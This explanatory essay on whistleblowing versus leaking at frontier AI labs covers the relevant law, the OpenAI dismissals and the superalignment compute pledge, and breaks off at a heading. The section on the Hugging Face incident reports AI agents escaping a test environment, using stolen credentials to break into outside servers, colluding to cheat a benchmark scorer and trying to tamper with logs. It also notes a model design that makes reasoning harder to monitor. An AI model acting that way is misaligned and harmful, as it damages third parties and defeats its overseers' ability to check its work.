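# Whistleblowing versus leaking: when disclosing frontier AI lab information is justified

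## What separates whistleblowing from leaking

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees see unpublished test results and unannounced incidents. Almost all of this information is confidential, and some of it is relevant to public safety. When an employee discloses it, supporters tend to call the disclosure whistleblowing, while the company tends to call it a leak. Often both are right, because the two words describe different features of the same act.

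A lab has ordinary reasons for secrecy. Rivals would like to know its training methods, and anyone who copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run the model without paying to build it. So employees sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to pass on confidential information. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid criticism, even if it rests wholly on public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".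 They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Such contracts cannot lawfully forbid every disclosure. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair alleging that OpenAI's agreements impeded such reports. They alleged that the agreements required the company's approval before any disclosure to federal authorities and made workers give up whistleblower awards, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Even an unenforceable clause can deter people who signed it if they don't know it is unenforceable.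 Senators Chris Coons and Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law on the subject with this "chilling effect" in mind, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

### Two definitions that overlap

Much of the research on whistleblowing starts from a definition in Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). A current or former member of an organisation blows the whistle by disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. The practices don't have to be illegal, and the recipient can be a colleague, so a researcher who tells the head of safety that a team skipped a required test has blown the whistle.

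Peter Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), proposed a narrower definition. Jubb's whistleblower has privileged access to an organisation's information and deliberately discloses serious wrongdoing, whether actual, suspected or anticipated, without being obliged to. The disclosure must get onto the public record and go to an outside body that could correct the wrongdoing, so telling only a manager does not count. Jubb was concerned with the clash between loyalty to an employer and duty to everyone else, which becomes acute only when the information leaves the organisation.

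Jubb's definition isolates the morally hard cases, but Near and Miceli's wider definition better fits both the law, which protects many internal reports, and the way most people at a lab would first raise a concern. In this wider sense, whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Danger is listed separately because a model can be hazardous even when its developer complies with every rule in force.

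A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, often made anonymously, whatever its content or aim. An engineer who sends a launch date to a gadget blog is leaking but not whistleblowing. The researcher who went to the head of safety blew the whistle without leaking anything. Someone who gives a newspaper documents showing that a lab concealed a dangerous failure has done both, and calling this a leak means only that the company did not authorise it.

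Whether a disclosure is authorised can be unclear. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), a study of secrecy in the US government, the legal scholar David Pozen described a wide range of disclosures that fall between true leaks and "plants", which superiors have approved. In these cases, superiors know roughly what is going on but neither permit it nor stop it. Researchers who discuss work with friends at other organisations may well be in a similar position until their company decides to enforce its policy.

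### Four questions to ask of a disclosure

Since one label does not exclude the other, it helps to take a case apart:

- What did the person disclose?
- To whom?
- Did the company, or the law, authorise it?
- Did the person act under their own name?

The main difference in content is that whistleblowing discloses evidence of wrongdoing or danger, while leaking discloses sensitive technical information, meaning weights, architecture, training methods, security details or attack methods that could help a rival, a thief or an attacker. The two can't always be separated, because proof that a lab guards its weights badly can also show a thief how to steal them.

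The recipient determines how widely the information is likely to spread and, under most statutes, whether the discloser has any protection. Authorisation can come from the company, as when a lab gives access to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, or from a statute that overrides the company's refusal. A source may be anonymous to everyone or only to readers, in which case the reporter can check the source's job and motives. Anonymity guards against retaliation, meaning dismissal or other punishment for raising a concern, but it also gives the public less information for judging the claim.

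### Public dissent and alleged spying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic, and he left two months before his shares there would have vested. Mills (2026) called him a whistleblower in the headline of *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios. In the interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

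This is better described as public dissent, open criticism of an employer that reveals nothing confidential. Near and Miceli's "illegitimate practices" could be stretched to cover a reckless race, but whistleblowing also requires a disclosure, and what the press reported from Coxon was opinion and prediction. The claim closest to inside information was that AI developers themselves think the technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, promptly wrote much the same under their own names.

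Dissent that reveals no secrets can still have a large effect. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and drew a broader reaction from US lawmakers than earlier statements by lab staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). But such dissent is also easy to dismiss, because it gives nobody a document to check. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quoted a senior House Democrat who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

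The other related act is covert collection. On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding an audio recorder in the company's executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, with its contents encrypted (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Officials describe an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, 2026, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*).

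The engineer pleaded not guilty in November. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, not espionage, and it carries up to five years in prison, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors say the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets out of the country for the engineer's wife and child, and a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. The defence lawyer says this person is a relative by marriage and called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). If the allegations are true, the act differs from a leak in the public interest. A hidden microphone records whatever people say in the room, so whoever plants it has not selected evidence of wrongdoing, and no one has suggested the recordings were meant for a regulator or a newspaper.

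### What the law protects, recipient by recipient

A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so two California laws matter most. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is a useful comparison because its protections can be broader.

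| Recipient | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, or colleague with power to investigate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public authority | Any government or law enforcement agency | State attorney general or a federal authority | The authority designated for the subject |
| Outside researcher or safety group, in private | No | No | Generally no |
| Press or public | No | No | Sometimes, under Article 15 |

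Section 1102.5 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that this leaves out risks that break no law. SB 53 partly fills that gap by also protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a "catastrophic risk", roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

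SB 53 protects this wider range of disclosures for a narrower group of people. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger must rely on section 1102.5 and identify a law that was broken. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrowing to late amendments.

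Even where the law protects whistleblowers, retaliation is also hard to prove. In California, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That favours the employee, but motives are still hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and coworkers who see it will conclude that speaking up is risky.

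**Regulators.** Reporting to a public authority is the best-protected way to take a concern outside a company, but trade secrets complicate it. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a lab could describe much of what its staff know as trade secrets. Federal law offers partial protection. Under 18 USC 1833(b), nobody is liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers a lawsuit filing made under seal. But it does not protect the employee's job, and its wording does not cover a danger that breaks no law. An employee could therefore report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, be protected from dismissal by SB 53, and still lack the federal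 immunity.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes at length a post on the law by Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI. Bullock reads existing law as protecting Californian whistleblowers from dismissal only when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, and not when they go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety groups and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one, but added that none of this made the dismissals right or acceptable.

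The lists of recipients in the two Californian laws support Bullock's point. The nearest thing to an exception is the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, sometimes even when they take those complaints to outsiders. But a model's danger to the public is not clearly a working condition. The European Directive has the same gap. It recognises internal reports, reports to authorities and public disclosure, but not a private conversation with one outside expert. Oddly, an employee might therefore be protected when disclosing a concern to the public but not when privately asking a specialist whether it is sound.

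Article 15 of the Directive protects a person who discloses a breach publicly, for instance to the press, in two situations. The first is when they have already reported it to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, and no appropriate action followed in the time allowed, normally three months and at most six. The second is when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or is unlikely to succeed, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. The European Court of Human Rights has a separate test for disclosures to the press.

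The disclosure must still concern a breach of EU law. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to infringements of that Act, and under the Act's timetable it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Directive works through the national laws of member states, so a lab's employee in Dublin or Paris can rely on it far more easily than one in San Francisco.

### The proposed federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Grassley, Coons and four other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), S. 1792, on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, when they make one of two kinds of report.

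An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. Badly guarded weights qualify, but a model that breaks out of its test environment qualifies only if a person could obtain the technology as a result. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The clause about danger would do nationally some of what SB 53 does in California, with no threshold of deaths or damage.

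The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* uses the words "reasonably believes", though Luskin describes the bill's standard as good faith. The difference could decide a case, because good faith concerns sincerity, while reasonable belief depends on what the facts available to the person would support. An employee who sincerely raises an alarm without supporting facts could fail the test, and one with a grudge and solid evidence could pass it.

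A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if no final decision came within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. These limits on contracts target the kind of agreement that OpenAI's staff complained of in 2024.

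Luskin calls the range of permitted recipients "very broad", which is true within government, where it covers regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and any member of Congress. It also includes supervisors and colleagues with power to act, but not journalists or outside safety groups, so the bill would not change the position Bullock describes. Luskin would like the bill to cover reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols, and notes that it offers no financial award like those the SEC pays to informants.

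In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the proposals before it, and any bill not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Three larger bills on frontier AI were also before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them on licensing, testing, liability and the pace of development, and mentions no whistleblower clause in any of them, but a newsletter's comparison is weak evidence that they contain none. Even without such a clause, the SAFE AI Act might change an insider's options, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A worried employee would then have a public official on site, a kind of recipient that Californian law already recognises.

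## Sharing with outside researchers: OpenAI's dismissals of 2024 and 2026

Researchers often ask outside specialists whether a safety concern is well founded. An employee who does so without permission usually has no legal protection, and the employee and the company may disagree about whether there was permission. Permission was a central question when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026. Each time, the company alleged that its researchers had mishandled confidential information, and the researchers replied that they had followed the working norms of the time.

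### A security memo and a planning document

The Information, relying on one unnamed person, first reported that OpenAI had fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, but it could not say what information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. He gave his side in June 2024 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Most of the public detail comes from that interview and concerns two separate texts.

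One was an internal memo on OpenAI's security, which Aschenbrenner thought "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He says he sent it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI suffered what he describes as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the company's leaders about security, and the leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board. The human resources department then gave him an official warning. By his account, someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist.

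The other text was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he says was "totally normal" at OpenAI then. He says he first checked it for sensitive information and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The copy he sent still linked to internal slides, but the recipients could not open the link.

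More than six months later, a lawyer questioned him. Aschenbrenner says the questions covered his views on AGI, whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he did in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI searched his digital records, found that he had shared the document, and fired him.

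This sequence could suggest that the company wanted to get rid of Aschenbrenner and looked for a reason, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* (2024) interpreted it. But OpenAI may already have been investigating a suspected leak. Aschenbrenner says the company accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also objected to his discussions with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project.

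He says that when he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line that mentioned planning for AGI by 2027–2028 but having no timelines for preparedness. He replies that the planning horizon was public, because the superalignment team had announced a four-year horizon when it launched. That answers only part of the objection, because a public research deadline is not quite the same as an internal expectation about when AGI will arrive. The line also revealed to outsiders that the company had set no dates for its safety preparations. A rival or a thief could do little with that fact, but it could embarrass OpenAI, and people concerned about safety would want to know it.

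The memo was internal whistleblowing because it stayed inside the company and described a security weakness to directors who had the power to make managers fix it. Patel offered a possible defence of OpenAI, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command, but also found it odd to treat the board as an outsider. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's leak allegation concerned only the planning document. But he also says OpenAI told him that this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the earlier warning over the memo. If that is accurate, his internal safety report led OpenAI to fire him over the document instead of warning him.

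OpenAI disputes this. It did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024, but a spokeswoman told The New York Times the following month that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security. The two accounts conflict on the most important point, and neither side has published a record of the dismissal meeting. Aschenbrenner has an obvious interest in defending his version. He also turned down close to $1 million in equity because he did not want to sign a nondisclosure agreement. This suggests that he cared about being free to speak, but it cannot show that he remembered the meeting correctly.

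The public knows almost nothing about Izmailov's case. The Information reported that he worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Both dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers* (2024). Aschenbrenner's interview explains only his own dismissal, so it is not evidence that Izmailov had shared the same document or raised any concern.

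### The Hugging Face incident and METR's inquiry

The dismissals of 2026 came soon after OpenAI had invited outsiders to examine a serious safety failure. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Two METR employees and a METR contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. The three published their findings on 26 August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt's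 (2026) post of the same title explains that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a universal cheat for a test called ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, while its own report, published the same day, also covered events before and after, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. That assurance covers the material within their remit. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of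 Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A letter of 9 September released by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

If the critics are right, information from outside the agreed week would have been especially valuable to the investigators. An employee would also have had a harder time claiming permission to share it. There is no public evidence that any of the three dismissed researchers shared such information.

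### What OpenAI and the three researchers say

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI for the inquiry, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

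The company has since repeated the charge without saying what the three did. It said on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*), and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It told Fortune that the three had shown a pattern of misconduct that included several violations.

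That statement followed a public letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). Each of the three gave a different account in the letter and in separate posts on X.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

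Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access with permission, for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving in her inbox alongside her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she says, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

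Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

These accounts do not all describe the same leak, and Wang's, if complete, involves no disclosure to an outsider. OpenAI could still be right about a pattern, since one investigation can uncover several unrelated breaches. But its refusal to give details makes it hard for the three to rebut the charge or for anyone else to assess it. The researchers also complained of rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation they say OpenAI never put to them.

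A more specific allegation appeared later in October. According to Constantin's *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The story appears to originate with The Wall Street Journal, so other sites that repeat it don't independently confirm it. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

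Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence, because they would appeal both to someone passing on secrets and to someone who doesn't want private conversations to pile up on a phone. They also make the dispute harder to resolve. If the app had already deleted the relevant messages, OpenAI would have had to infer their content from other evidence, and the researchers could not produce them in their own defence.

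Bloomberg's report and the later one also describe the information differently. The architecture of infrastructure suggests the computing systems OpenAI uses to train and run models, while model designs are the structure of the models themselves. Both would be sensitive technical information. An employee could have discussed either without revealing any wrongdoing, or could have needed some technical detail to explain a danger.

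### The article about the Astra model

The three researchers also denied being the source of a 1 September 2026 article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and people or automated monitors can check this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception. The article raised concerns about a technique behind Astra and a supposed new architecture that would make such monitoring harder.

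The public has an interest in knowing that a lab's newest model is harder to supervise, but a source who describes the technique responsible to make the warning credible may help rivals copy it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their own work on limits that would apply across companies. They did not explain how, but a lab may become less willing to give up a design once it hears that a competitor is already benefiting from it.

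Their point about motive is reasonable, but it cannot prove that their denial is true. In its published statements, OpenAI does not accuse them of being the article's source, and they say they do not know who was.

Researchers can warn about a risk without revealing how a model is designed. In their letter, the researchers mention a drop, whose cause Korbak had helped to identify, in the monitorability of "Astra-class models", but they don't describe how those models work. They also quote public statements by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that chain-of-thought monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Such warnings reveal little to a competitor, but they also leave outsiders with little to check, which is one reason evaluators want access to the models and to the people who build them.

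### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

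The lawmakers' description is hard to reconcile with the researchers' defence. The three deny having given confidential information to outsiders, and Korbak and Balesni describe their outside contacts as part of their jobs. If that is true, they may have been dismissed unfairly, but their contacts with METR and other companies were ordinary work. No published evidence shows that any of the three used those contacts to report wrongdoing or danger, as a whistleblower would. Their letter of 8 October raised safety concerns with bodies able to act on them, but they sent it after OpenAI dismissed them.

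The lawmakers had a stronger example of an internal warning. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Casar and his colleagues complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter.

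They asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Press coverage up to early December does not appear to include a reply from OpenAI, though the company may have answered privately.

### Four acts compared

The dismissals involve at least four different acts, and the four questions asked of any disclosure give different answers for each.

| Act | What did the person disclose? | To whom? | Authorised? | Under their own name? |
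|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security memo | Alleged weaknesses in OpenAI's protection against theft | Colleagues, senior leaders, then board members | Disputed: HR warned him for sending it to the board | Yes |
| Aschenbrenner's planning document | Ideas on safety and security, with a line about AGI by 2027–2028 | Three outside researchers | Disputed: he calls such sharing normal, OpenAI called it a leak | Yes, from his work account |
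| Korbak's contacts with METR | Information for the Hugging Face inquiry; details unpublished | An outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited in | The contact was; OpenAI reportedly objected to the way he conducted it | Yes |
| The Signal chats | Disputed: reportedly suspected model designs, but the three deny sharing confidential information | Greenblatt | Unclear | Apparently, though in private chats with disappearing messages |

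The memo is the easiest to classify because nobody says it left the company. Whether OpenAI retaliated against Aschenbrenner for it is still an open question, which depends on whether the company would have dismissed him over the planning document alone. The planning document is a weaker candidate for whistleblowing. He was asking for comments on his ideas, and even the line about preparedness reached the three researchers as part of a draft, not as a complaint. Sharing it was a leak only if OpenAI had not permitted him to do so, which would be hard to establish if colleagues did the same and OpenAI did not object.

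OpenAI wanted METR to have information and chose Korbak to help supply it, but that did not permit him to share anything he liked through any channel, just as an accountant who helps auditors cannot give them every company file. But if OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation, it had less reason to treat a misjudgment as grave misconduct, unless Korbak shared something he clearly knew was off limits.

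The last two acts may overlap, because Greenblatt was one of METR's three investigators. A message from Korbak to Greenblatt in August could have been part of the inquiry, but a message about model designs after the report came out would be much harder to justify that way. No one has published the dates of the chats or shown that Wang or Balesni had the same reason as Korbak to write to Greenblatt.

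OpenAI holds most of the missing evidence. It has not published Aschenbrenner's document, the findings of either investigation, or the policies that it says the three researchers violated. It may have good reasons to withhold the document and the findings, which could contain the information it wants to protect, but the policies should be less sensitive. If OpenAI published its rules on contact with outside evaluators as they stood in summer 2026, with the date of each change, readers could at least judge whether those rules were as clear as the company says.

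## Anonymous reports to the press: the computing power promised to OpenAI's superalignment team

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI much smarter than people. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team, and former insiders began telling reporters that it had never received close to that amount. Most of these sources are anonymous, unlike Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who defended themselves under their own names. Only OpenAI has the figures that would confirm or refute the sources' claims.

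### What Fortune's sources said

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published by Fortune on 21 May, drew on about six people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI never set the promised compute aside and the team's allocation never came near 20%. Instead, the team drew on the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects between budget meetings, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

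The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence once Altman returned. On their account, the team's main problem was losing a political protector. A sixth source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean OpenAI may never have had a plan for keeping its promise.

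One source added that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Fortune did not report how often OpenAI refused other teams' flex requests. If it refused most of them, its refusals of the superalignment team's requests are evidence of a chip shortage more than of neglect. But a company promises a fixed share of chips so that the work will get them even during a shortage.

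### What Leike and OpenAI said openly

Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, criticised OpenAI under his own name when he resigned. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". The posts Fortune quoted confirm that the team was short of compute, but they don't mention the promised 20% or give any other figure, so they don't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

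Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. In Kahn's account of their post, they did not dispute the shortage.

OpenAI addressed the pledge only when Congress asked. In a July 2024 letter, Brian Schatz and four other US senators cited Fortune's article and asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and, if not, what the actual percentage would be. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. His letter said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman wrote much the same on X on 1 August. Neither said how much compute OpenAI had provided so far.

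The original announcement gives this reading some support. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also said "we expect many teams to contribute", so it could keep the pledge without giving all the compute to one team. But OpenAI promised the compute for a specific problem, the alignment of superintelligence. "Safety efforts" is a much wider category that could include ordinary work on the behavior of current products. It might even include the safety monitoring described in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, where Constantin (2026) reported that the company introduced it in August 2026. That 20% is the extra compute used to run a safeguard, and it resembles the figure in the pledge only by coincidence.

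### Does 1–2% break the promise?

The New Yorker published a more precise number in 2026. After an 18-month investigation, it reported that the team had received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. In an interview for the same investigation, Altman explained the departure of safety researchers by saying that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark may reflect priorities, but it is not evidence for the percentage.

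The gap between the 20% OpenAI promised and the 1–2% the New Yorker reported may be smaller than it looks. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the New Yorker's figure may be a share of a later, larger total. daily.dev's summary does not specify which total the New Yorker used.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by mid-2023. On a generous reading of the pledge, alignment work gets 20 units in each of the four years. On a less generous reading, it gets 20 units in total over the four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company's capacity then grows to 400 units, a team with 1–2% of it has between 4 and 8 units. That is far below 20, but it may be enough to meet the less generous reading.

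| Company's total capacity | What 1–2% amounts to | If the pledge means 20 units a year | If the pledge means 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1–2 units | Broken | Broken |
| 250 units | 2.5–5 units | Broken | Kept only at 2% |
| 400 units | 4–8 units | Broken | Kept at 1.25% or more |
| 1,000 units | 10–20 units | Kept only at 2% | Kept |

The team existed for only ten months. For 1–2% to meet the promise, OpenAI's capacity would have had to grow at least two and a half times in that period under the less generous reading, and tenfold under the more generous one.

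A back-loaded schedule is harder to rule out, because OpenAI could provide most of the compute in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. The superalignment team could not benefit from that, because OpenAI dissolved it in 2024, but other teams could. So in May 2024 nobody could have proved that OpenAI had broken the literal pledge. They could have proved only that OpenAI had given the team very little compute and had no schedule that the team knew of.

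To settle the matter, a source would have to supply:

- the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received
- the compute the team actually used in each quarter, and what other teams spent on the same problem
- the company's total in those quarters, if the source gives the team's share as a percentage of it
- any internal document that set a schedule or defined which work counted

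A source could give the team's usage as a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, without disclosing OpenAI's total capacity, which a rival would like to know. That percentage would answer most of the question of whether the team got what it was promised, and it would reveal nothing about how OpenAI builds its models.

### What readers lose when a source is anonymous

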